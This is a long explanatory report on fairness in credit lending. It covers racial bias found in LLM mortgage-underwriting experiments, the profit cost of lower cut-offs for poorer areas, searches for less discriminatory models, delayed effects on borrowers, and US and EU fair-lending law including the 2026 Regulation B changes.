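Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, gave language models real US loan applications and asked whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. They varied only the applicant's stated race and credit score, so any racial difference in the answers had to come from the model's response to race. Their main tests used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and they also tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Meta's Llama 3.

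The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval, and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate. The gaps were largest for applicants with low scores and for riskier loans, so they would most affect people near a lender's cut-off.

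Telling the model to make unbiased decisions nearly removed the gap in approvals. This remedy is easy to apply, but it depends on the lender knowing to give the instruction and on the model following it in every case.

The August 2025 version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, signals race either directly or through the borrower's name and location. The indirect signals are more realistic, because a lender would be unlikely to tell a model an applicant's race. Bowen and colleagues again found more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants across several generations of models, and that simple prompt changes could reduce the gaps. Other researchers who have used subtle racial cues warn against relying on prompts alone and argue for changing how the model processes the application internally.

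When the application contained no sign of race, the models' recommendations correlated strongly with real lenders' decisions. A race-blind language model might therefore reproduce existing approval gaps, including those that come from differences in credit scores.

These experiments measure unequal treatment of identical applicants, whereas most of the studies of credit-scoring models measure how well a model predicts default. The experiments therefore don't show whether a language model would predict repayment by low-income applicants better or worse than a credit score does. Newer models have replaced those tested in the 2024 version, so the size of the gaps may have changed. A lender that wants to use a current model would have to rerun the experiment with its own prompts and applications.

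## What does closing a gap cost lenders and borrowers?

A lender that approves more of the people its model wrongly refuses will also approve more people who default. The cost depends mainly on how many refused applicants are just below the cut-off. In the main US study of the question, equalizing true positive rates between poorer and richer areas cost a simulated lender about 0.6% of its profit. In the three-band example, the same step would cost 63% of profit.

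### A lower cut-off in poorer areas

Meursault and colleagues tested group-specific cut-offs on a sample of Equifax files. They scored everyone with the same model, then lowered the minimum score only in low- and moderate-income (LMI) areas until the true positive rate there matched the rate elsewhere. In the 2014–15 files used to fit the last of their models, this raised the rate in LMI areas from 85% to about 91%. A Philadelphia Fed article gives the example of a lender that cuts its minimum score from 700 to 650 for applicants in these areas. It is unclear whether US law would allow this.

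They measured the cost with the formula behind their single cut-off, in which one default cancels the gain from four repaid loans:

profit = repayers approved − 4 × defaulters approved

A loan to someone whose chance of repaying is q therefore earns, on average,

q − 4 × (1 − q) = 5q − 4

This is zero when q is 80%, 0.75 when it is 95% and −1.5 when it is 50%.

Meursault and colleagues then applied the cut-offs to later files, from 2004 to 2019, and rescaled profit so that the best result was 1,000.

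| Model | Cut-offs | Profit | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | one | just under 990 | 7 points |
| XGBoost | one | 1,000 | not closed |
| XGBoost | two | just under 995 | about 0 |

XGBoost with two cut-offs earned more than the older model with one. It separates repayers from defaulters more accurately, so it approves fewer defaulters for any given number of repayers. This added about 1% to profit, and closing the gap took away about 0.6%. In the 2025 journal version, Meursault and colleagues again conclude that the gains from machine learning outweigh the cost of separate cut-offs.

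That comparison understates the policy's cost, because a lender can adopt XGBoost and keep a single cut-off. For a lender that already uses such a model, or would have switched anyway, closing the gap costs the full 0.6%. The better argument for combining the two changes is political, because a regulator that asks for lower cut-offs when lenders upgrade their models still leaves those lenders better off than before.

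The profit formula leaves out staff and funding costs and differences in interest rates, so a 0.6% loss on this measure is not a 0.6% loss in a bank's earnings. If overheads took up 80% of the measured profit, the same loss would be 3% of what remained. The data also combine many lenders' customers, and the study assumes that people would repay a new loan as reliably as they repaid their existing debts.

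### Who got the extra loans

With the lower cut-off, the share of people in LMI areas who were approved and repaid rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, and the share who were approved and defaulted rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. For every extra person who defaulted, about five more got a loan and repaid it.

These shares don't fit the reported cost. Under the study's formula, the changes would add 9.6 − 4 × 1.8 = 2.4 units of profit for every 100 people in these areas, but the study reports that the lender's profit fell. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the five-to-one ratio and the 0.6% are best read as approximate.

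Meursault and colleagues count approved borrowers as winners if they repay and losers if they default. Fuster and colleagues used a looser test that counted anyone with a lower predicted risk as a winner. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, the Meursault team's guide for general readers, lists lower profits and harm to borrowers who default among the costs of the policy.

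### Why the three-band lender pays so much more

With one cut-off, the lender in the three-band example earns 525 units from higher-income applicants and 225 from lower-income ones, all from the top band. To equalize the true positive rates, it would need to make 317 more loans, all to lower-income people in the bottom band. It would lose an average of 1.5 units on each, or 476 in total.

The lender has cheaper ways to equalize the rates, but they work by refusing more higher-income people.

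| Policy | Higher-income repayers approved | Lower-income repayers approved | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 94.3% | 72.4% | 750 |
| Approve 317 more lower-income people | 94.3% | 94.3% | 274 |
| Refuse the higher-income middle band, and approve 52 more lower-income people | 76.0% | 76.0% | 672 |
| Refuse the higher-income middle band and 33 higher-income people in the top band | 72.4% | 72.4% | 725 |

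The last policy is the cheapest, and it approves no additional lower-income applicants. Hardt and colleagues' original method picks the pair of cut-offs that earns the most, which can make the cut-off stricter for the better-off group. Meursault and colleagues avoided this by holding the cut-off outside LMI areas fixed, so their 0.6% cost comes only from extra approvals.

The example exaggerates the cost because nobody in it has a chance of repaying between 50% and 80%, whereas real scores fill that range. Suppose the 400 people in the lower-income bottom band still had an average chance of 50%, but half were spread evenly between 60% and 80% and the other half between 20% and 40%. To close a gap of only 6 points, as in the Philadelphia study, the lender would need 43.5 more lower-income repayers.

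| Lower-income people below the cut-off | Extra loans | Average chance of repaying | Loss | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 50% | 87 | 50% | 130.5 | 17% |
| Spread out, with 200 between 60% and 80% | 56 | 77% | 7.9 | 1.1% |

In the second case, the lender lowers its cut-off only from 80% to about 74%, and each extra loan loses an average of 0.14 units. The cost also depends on the size of the lower-income group, which makes up half the applicants in the example. People in LMI areas make up 18% of the up-to-date borrowers in the Philadelphia data, and at that share the cost would drop to about 0.3% of profit.

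In the spread-out case, closing half of the 6-point gap would cost 1.9 units, about a quarter of the cost of closing all of it. The first people the lender adds are closest to breaking even, so the last few points of any gap cost the most to close.

The real cost could be higher for two reasons. If scores overstate lower-income applicants' chances of repaying, as the Federal Reserve found for residents of low-income tracts, the lender is already losing money on the lowest-scoring ones it approves. The gap may also be wider than 6 points. In Hardt and colleagues' study, equalizing true positive rates across four racial groups reduced the lender's profit by about 7%.

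### Searching for a fairer model

A lender can look for another model that applies the same rule to everyone but refuses fewer people from one group, instead of changing the cut-off for that group. US lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a lender may be liable if such an alternative would have served its business equally well.

The search is possible because many different models can be about equally accurate. For example, two models could each make 200 mistakes about the 2,000 applicants in the example above.

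| | Model A: lower-income | Model A: higher-income | Model B: lower-income | Model B: higher-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers refused | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Defaulters approved | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Approval rate | 68.5% | 91.5% | 72.5% | 87.5% |

Both models are right 90% of the time and make the same number of each kind of mistake, so they are equally profitable. But the approval gap is 23 points for model A and 15 for model B. According to *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), retraining alone can produce differences like this, because training usually involves chance, such as which records the software draws and the order in which it processes them.

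Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that group sizes and repayment rates limit which combinations of accuracy and approval gap a model can reach. In the example, a perfect model would approve 150 more higher-income people than lower-income ones. Each mistake can shrink that difference by only one person, so a model with equal approval rates must make at least 150 mistakes and can't be right more than 92.5% of the time. Most real models are well below such limits, and they find that a model with a smaller gap exists in most reasonable settings. Finding the best one is computationally intractable in general, but they argue that this rarely prevents a lender from finding a better one.

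Equal approval rates are a weak goal on their own because, with the same numbers, a lender could reach them by approving 150 lower-income people who will default. Caro and Nelson (2024) note in *The Arity of Disparity* that the traditional analysis of alternatives looks only at whether groups get equal decisions. By that measure, an extra loan to someone who defaults counts as much as one to someone who repays.

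### How lenders search

Most of the lenders' staff and advisers interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* described a basic method called drop-one analysis. The analyst removes one variable, retrains the model, checks how accuracy and the approval gap change, and then tries the next variable. One engineer called it "an old school method" that no longer works. In a model with hundreds of related variables, removing one may change little because others can provide similar information.

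A few firms train thousands of candidate models with different settings and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1–2% of the best. They use applicants' race or sex only to compare finished models, which their lawyers accept more readily than using that data in training. Many firms bar the people who build models from seeing any demographic data or test results. One engineer said that when a model failed, its builders "would just be told to change the model", without learning what was wrong with it.

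Lenders usually negotiate how much accuracy they will give up. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three rules of thumb. An alternative model may qualify if its accuracy is within one or two percentage points of the current model's, if it falls within the current model's margin of error, or if it outperforms an earlier version the lender used.

Many lenders are stricter than any of these. One interviewee described modellers who would reject an alternative with a KS of 0.49 because the original had 0.5. Another had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful, though no ordinary test sample could detect a difference that small. Some of the same firms let a model in use deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, which weakens the claim that small losses of accuracy are unacceptable.

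### What the searches found

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, replaced trial and error with a search over every linear model, meaning every possible set of weights on the variables. They look for the model with the smallest gap between groups in the share of repayers refused. It must not refuse a larger share of all repayers than the original model, or approve a larger share of defaulters. They limit both rates because a model could otherwise keep its accuracy by replacing mistaken refusals with mistaken approvals, which cost the lender more.

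The software searches the possible weights, recording whether each model misclassifies each applicant and discarding groups of models that can't beat the best found so far. If it finishes, it has either found the fairest linear model or shown that no linear model meets the conditions, though a non-linear model might be better.

The 18 audits covered three public datasets: home-equity borrowers, German loan applicants, and a census file used to predict income. The home-equity audits compared borrowers with thin and thicker credit files, while the others compared men and women. Each audit began with a logistic regression or a random forest, and some simulated a tighter lending policy or a fall in repayment. The search found a fairer alternative in all 18 audits, and in 15 the gap was still smaller on data the search had not used.

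The gains were not free on the new data, however. This is the result for one logistic regression on the home-equity data:

| | Original, search data | Alternative, search data | Original, new data | Alternative, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in repayers refused, thin against thicker files | 13.9 points | 3.3 points | 10.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Repayers refused | 52.3% | 50.9% | 51.2% | 52.1% |
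| Defaulters approved | 9.6% | 8.6% | 11.6% | 12.6% |

On the data used for the search, the alternative was better in every row. On new data it still closed most of the gap, but it made slightly more of both kinds of mistake than the original. In 15 of the 18 audits, the alternative approved a larger share of defaulters than the original did on new data. In every audit of the German loans, where the test sample had only about 200 people, that share rose by more than ten percentage points. The study shows that fairer models are common, but gives weaker evidence that they are as accurate as the originals.

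Some of this shortfall is predictable. Laufer and colleagues point out that a rule can always be made to look perfect on a complete record of past applicants, for example by approving exactly those known to have repaid, but such a rule is useless for the next applicant. They argue that a court should ask how an alternative is likely to perform in future, and should be more suspicious of one that is more complex than the model it would replace. They also tested randomly generated alternatives on real datasets, and some reduced the approval gap on new data without performing worse.

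A lender could in principle go on retraining forever, so Hays and colleagues worked out when it can reasonably stop. It should train another model only if

value of a one-point cut in the gap × expected cut from one more model > cost of training it

If a model costs $500 to train and the lender values each point cut from the gap at $50,000, it should stop training models once the next one is expected to cut the gap by less than 0.01 points. The lender doesn't know the expected cut, but one procedure uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit that the expected cut is very unlikely to exceed. In tests of the procedure on credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10.

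So simple retraining can soon stop shrinking the gap. To shrink it further, a lender would have to change something else, such as the variables, the type of model or the data. US lenders have little reason to do this specifically for low-income applicants, because income is not a protected trait. *The Fair Lending Model* found that firms mostly test for race and sex, even though the law covers other traits.

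### Do the extra borrowers gain?

A refused applicant who would have repaid loses out, but a loan can also hurt a borrower who defaults. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues modelled this by letting a borrower's score rise after repayment and fall after a default. They showed that in this model a fairness rule can fail to help the disadvantaged group, or even harm it.

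In their lending simulation, a default lowers a score by twice as much as a repayment raises it. With a rise of 75 points and a fall of 150, the average change for someone whose chance of repaying is q is

75 × q − 150 × (1 − q) = 225q − 150

Borrowers benefit on average from a loan when their probability of repayment, q, is above two-thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan refuses everyone below 80%, so a lower cut-off would help people between 67% and 80% on average. If a default costs the lender only twice what a repaid loan earns, it already accepts everyone above 67%, and lowering the cut-off would harm the additional borrowers on average.

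The two versions of the three-band example fall on opposite sides of this line, although the lender satisfies equal opportunity in both. The 317 extra borrowers with a 50% chance of repaying would lose an average of 37.5 points each. In the spread-out version, the 56 extra borrowers have an average repayment chance of 77% and would gain an average of about 24 points each.

There is little evidence on how additional borrowers actually fare. In Blattner and Nelson's study, the low-income borrowers whom banks added before Community Reinvestment Act examinations kept up with their mortgages about 86% of the time. That estimate is very uncertain, but even the low end of its range, about 70%, is above two-thirds. These borrowers were homeowners refinancing, though, so defaulting could mean losing a home, which is worse than losing 150 credit-score points.

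### When a loan pays off later

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask whether lenders too can gain from lower cut-offs when borrowers return for another loan. For example, an applicant with a 79% chance of repaying is just below break-even for a lender that earns one unit on a repaid loan and loses four on a default. The first loan loses 0.05 units on average. If repaying it raises the applicant's chance of repaying again to 88%, a second loan earns 0.40 units on average. If the applicant defaults, the lender refuses the second loan and loses nothing more. The second round is therefore worth 0.79 × 0.40 = 0.32 units on average, compared with the 0.05 lost on the first loan.

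The argument fails for an applicant well below the cut-off. If the applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, the first loan loses 1.5 units on average, and if repaying it raises that chance to only 60%, the lender will still refuse a second loan.

Valdrighi and colleagues simulated this with the Federal Reserve's 2003 credit scores for Black and white people. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned and lowered the borrower's score by 150 points. A refusal lowered the score by 50 points. They tested lending policies that put different weights on fairness. For each policy, they simulated one round of lending, updated everyone's score, and applied the same cut-offs again.

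When fairness meant improving the approval rate of the worse-off group, policies that put little weight on it were poor choices. Some fairer policy always did at least as well for both the lender and Black applicants in the second round. The lender's most profitable cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. This table shows the highest cut-off that no fairer policy beat:

| Rise in score after repayment | Cut-off for Black applicants |
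|---|---|
| 37.5 points | about 620 |
| 75 points | about 580 |
| 150 points | about 550 |

The cut-off for white applicants did not change. When fairness instead meant shrinking the gap between the groups, the lender also raised the white cut-off, from about 600 towards 700. It lost good customers from the larger group, and its second-round results were best when it ignored fairness.

The simulation probably makes lower cut-offs look cheaper than they are. It compares only the lender's second-round results, so it leaves out losses on the first loans. These losses are tiny just below break-even but could be large for a lender that drops its cut-off from 655 to 550. The score changes are also assumptions, and the model assumes that a borrower whose score rises has actually become more likely to repay.

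Valdrighi and colleagues also show that a lender's measured accuracy can rise because its borrowers are doing worse. They simulated a lender that counts every wrong decision as a cost, including refusing someone who would have repaid. In an extreme case where repayment never raises a score and a default lowers it by 150 points, approving more Black applicants reduced their average chance of repaying. Yet the lender's accuracy rose, because it now correctly refused many of the people who had defaulted.

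## What does the law require lenders to measure?

US law does not require lenders to calculate an AUC, a true positive rate or any other fairness statistic for each group. It bars discrimination, and lenders have mostly checked their own compliance by comparing groups' approval rates and prices. In 2026 federal agencies removed much of the pressure to make these comparisons, though courts and states could restore some of it. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that build credit-scoring systems to look for bias, but it doesn't name a measure either.

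### Treatment and impact

Two federal statutes matter most. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 and widened in 1976, covers every kind of credit, including business loans. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages and other loans tied to a home, and protects race, color, religion, national origin, sex, disability and families with children. Neither statute treats low income as a protected trait, so a lender whose model makes more mistakes about poorer applicants can break these laws only if the model also harms a protected group.

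Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, for example by requiring a higher score from Black applicants. Disparate impact, which requires no intent, comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. In 1977 the Federal Reserve added this "effects test" to Regulation B, the ECOA rules it was then responsible for writing.

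The two equally accurate models, A and B, show how a disparate-impact claim works. If the lower-income group were women and the higher-income group men, Model A would approve 68.5% of women and 91.5% of men, an approval-rate ratio of 0.75. A woman it refused would first have to show that the model caused the gap. The lender could answer that the model meets a legitimate business need because it predicts default. She could still win by showing that another model would meet that need equally well with a smaller disparity. Model B would qualify, since it makes the same number of each kind of mistake and has a ratio of 0.83.

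### What lenders compute

To look for disparate treatment, a lender compares people who are alike in everything it may lawfully consider. It typically fits a regression of approvals or interest rates on credit score, debt-to-income ratio and similar factors, and checks whether a gap between groups remains. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo's study of mortgages is an example.

The lender also has to check how its staff use their discretion. If loan officers make exceptions for 12 of every 100 white applicants just below the cut-off and for 5 of every 100 Black applicants, an audit of the model alone would miss the disparity, because the model rejected all of these applicants.

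To test for disparate impact, a lender first measures the unadjusted gap between groups, using the approval-rate ratio and often the standardized mean difference in scores or prices. If the gap is large, the lender documents the business reason for the model and searches for an alternative.

Prediction errors have had a smaller role, partly because of the data. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, mortgage lenders report their decisions and prices to the government, but not whether borrowers repaid. The doctrine also treats accuracy mainly as the lender's defence. A lender can support a claim of business need by showing that its model predicts default well overall, even if it predicts poorly for one group. A claimant could argue that a lender has little justification for refusing members of her group based on a model with an AUC near 0.5 within that group, but the usual tests don't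 check accuracy within groups.

Regulation B contains one test of accuracy. Under the official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a lender whose scoring system uses age must keep checking that the system predicts risk, for example by calculating the delinquency rate in each score band. The check covers the whole portfolio, so a score could pass it even if Black and white borrowers with the same score defaulted at different rates, a difference Bakker and colleagues found.

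### How the rule changed in 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as they could. That November the CFPB, which took over most of the Federal Reserve's powers under ECOA in 2011, proposed removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most opposed, and adopted the proposal without substantive changes. It published the final rule on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July.

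The effects test no longer applies under the new Regulation B. A neutral criterion violates the rule only if it is a proxy for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of that trait.

The intent requirement matters for machine learning because a model can sort people by group without anyone designing it to, as the tree model that combined store cards and car loans did. Under the old rule, that model's effect on approvals could support a claim. Under the new one, the model is lawful unless the lender intended it to sort people by group. Courts would have to decide whether a lender that discovers such a pattern and keeps the model has the necessary intent. A lender that never tests avoids this question, so the new rule gives lenders a reason not to test.

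The rule could also discourage lenders from searching for less discriminatory models. A lender that chooses one model over another because it approves more women is taking sex into account. The CFPB argues that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race or sex, which raises constitutional problems. Some commenters asked the bureau to confirm that lenders could still use proxies to estimate their applicants' demographics and test their own compliance. The bureau declined because it thought the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The rule does not forbid such tests, and lenders may still collect information for a formal self-test that they would otherwise be barred from collecting.

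Regulation B also bars lenders from discouraging people from applying because of a protected trait. The ban used to cover practices as well as words, but now covers only statements and images. The change matters for measurement because approval rates leave out people who never applied. A bank that seeks customers only in white neighbourhoods could have equal approval rates for Black and white applicants and still lend to very few Black people.

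### Special purpose credit programs

ECOA lets lenders run special purpose credit programs for people who have trouble getting credit. Regulation B used to let a bank limit such a program to Black or female borrowers, for example, if they would probably have been refused or offered worse terms under its usual standards. These programs were the clearest legal way to apply different lending standards to different groups.

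For-profit lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special-purpose credit programs. They can use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance only with evidence that each borrower would otherwise have been denied the credit because of that trait. Consumer advocates objected that no lender would provide such evidence, since refusing someone for that reason is generally illegal. The CFPB replied that lenders seeking an exception to the ban on discrimination should have to explain why they need it. Programs that non-profit organisations run, or that a law expressly authorises, are still available.

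On 17 June the CFPB withdrew its 2020 guidance on how for-profit lenders could set up these programs, calling it outdated because of the new rule, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026). Volkova (2026) reported on 25 August in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* that seven federal agencies had rescinded a 2022 document encouraging lenders to offer these programs.

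The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported the decision on 7 August.

### The lawsuits

In May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance and other advocacy groups sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., to overturn the CFPB's rule. On 29 October the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed another suit in Massachusetts. That suit challenges the rule's end to disparate-impact liability, its narrower ban on discouragement and its limits on special purpose programs, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

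The main dispute is whether ECOA's wording covers disparate impact. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits their purpose. The employment statute in *Griggs* covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA only prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" a protected trait, and the CFPB concludes that it covers only intentional discrimination.

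The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the Massachusetts plaintiffs, sets out the opponents' reply in its guide *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). The Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, and Congress passed ECOA three years later. In 1976 a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs* as a guide. Federal agencies then accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA for about 50 years.

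The CFPB answers that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably in *Griggs*, and that a committee report can't supply words missing from a statute. It also points out that few appeals courts have examined whether ECOA covers disparate impact. Two assumed without deciding that it does. Two others found that it does but didn't analyse the text, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds.

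The challengers' best argument may be that the Fair Housing Act's ban on discrimination in home loans, like ECOA's ban, does not mention effects, yet the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the housing ban covers disparate impact. The CFPB responds that other parts of the housing statute do mention effects, and that the section on home loans exempts appraisers in a way that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination counted. ECOA has neither feature. This distinction is reasonable, but accepting it would require a court to give nearly identical bans on lending discrimination different meanings.

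The CFPB also thinks disparate-impact liability could deter lenders from adopting new methods, including AI models, that would expand credit. Opponents of the bureau's position reply that intent is very hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. They also say the bureau gave no examples of lenders considering protected traits to avoid liability. The few firms in *The Fair Lending Model* that compare finished models by race or sex come close to being examples, but they don't use those traits to score anyone.

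The Washington suit also challenges how the CFPB made the rule. According to NCLC, the plaintiffs argue that the bureau allowed too little time for comments, analysed costs and benefits inadequately and skipped a required review of the effects on small businesses. They also dispute the acting director's authority. A court could overturn the rule on one of these grounds without deciding what ECOA means.

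According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The current Court prefers statutory text to committee reports, which probably helps the CFPB.

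### Claims that remain

| Type of claim | Credit card or personal loan | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment, federal law | yes, under ECOA | yes, under ECOA and the Fair Housing Act |
| Disparate impact, federal law | only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading of ECOA | yes, under the Fair Housing Act |
| Disparate impact, state law | in some states | in some states |

Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages because the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling allowing them was based on the Fair Housing Act itself. In January 2026 the housing department proposed to repeal its regulation on such claims, but NCLC notes that the right to sue would survive the repeal. The Court requires a claimant to identify the policy that caused a gap in approvals, not just show that the gap exists.

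For other loans, a refused applicant can ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA. Even if the court agrees, applicants refused while the rule is in force could find it hard to get compensation, because ECOA protects lenders that follow an official regulation in good faith, including one that a court later strikes down.

State laws fill some of the gaps in federal law. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a law against credit discrimination, and some of these laws protect more groups than ECOA does. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. In May 2026 Maryland added protections against policies with discriminatory effects to its fair housing law.

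California's legislature passed a bill that would let the state step up enforcement of discrimination laws in lending and housing. The bill was not yet law when Place (2026) reported on it on 3 September in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*.

These differences affect which statistics are worth computing. A national mortgage lender still has good reason to calculate approval-rate ratios and look for alternative models. For this reason, the legal analysis *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (Mondaq, 2026) warns lenders against abandoning disparate-impact tests. A card issuer that operates only in states without disparate-impact liability has much less reason to run these tests.

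### Could a lender use a lower cut-off in poorer areas?

Federal law probably allows a lender to use the lower cut-off for low- and moderate-income (LMI) areas that Meursault and colleagues simulated, but nothing requires it.

Suppose a card issuer refuses anyone with a score below 623 but accepts people in LMI areas from 600. An applicant who scores 601 would get a card if she lived in an LMI area but not if she lived in a richer one. If refused, she could not sue under ECOA just because the issuer used her address, since neither her address nor her neighbourhood's income is a protected trait.

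While the CFPB was writing its rule, industry commenters asked whether lenders could still run programs for particular places or income levels, including low- and moderate-income areas. The CFPB confirmed that such programs don't need a special purpose exemption if they are open to people regardless of race, sex or other protected traits, and if the criteria "are not proxies or pretexts" for those traits.

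The main legal risk therefore comes from the issuer's reason for choosing the areas. LMI areas have a larger share of Black and Hispanic residents than richer areas. If internal emails showed that the issuer tried several maps and kept the one that led to the most approvals for Black applicants, a white applicant just outside the chosen areas could argue that the issuer had deliberately used address as a proxy for race. An issuer that followed the Philadelphia method would face less legal risk, because that method relies on the standard definition of LMI areas and never uses race.

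A mortgage lender must also consider disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. If people outside LMI areas are disproportionately white, a white applicant with a score between the two cut-offs could claim that the policy harms white people as a group. The lender could reply that serving poorer neighbourhoods is a legitimate aim, which the Community Reinvestment Act encourages banks to pursue. This seems a strong defence, though a court could ask whether the lender could achieve the same aim with less disparity. State law might add further limits.

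Separate cut-offs by race, as in Hardt and colleagues' simulation, would be disparate treatment under both federal statutes. Since July 2026, for-profit lenders can no longer use a special purpose program to justify race-based cut-offs under ECOA.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Article 10 requires the company that builds such a system to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The system's technical documentation must give its accuracy for the specific groups it is meant for, as well as its overall accuracy.

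The documentation rule comes closer than anything in Regulation B to requiring a measure of performance gaps. But the Act doesn't specify whether to use AUC, calibration or error rates, and it sets no maximum gap. A builder could report nearly equal AUCs for two groups, as in the three-band example, while a lender using the system approved far fewer repayers from one of them. The Act also requires lenders to assess which groups a high-risk credit-scoring system could harm, and how, before they first use it.

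Model builders may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards when they can't otherwise detect and correct bias. Most US lenders outside the mortgage market can only infer race.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date these duties would begin for high-risk uses such as credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the actual date depends on the outcome of that proposal. It is also debatable whether the Act covers simple scorecards, since Commission guidance from February 2025 suggests that some uses of logistic regression fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

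Separate EU laws on race and sex discrimination in goods and services already prohibit unjustified indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. A 2023 consumer credit directive, with national rules due to apply from 20 November 2026, may also offer some protection to people with low incomes. It bars lenders from discriminating on any ground in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including property and social origin. Lenders may still offer different terms when objective criteria justify them. They would presumably count ability to repay as one, so the directive is unlikely to stop them from refusing people because they earn too little.
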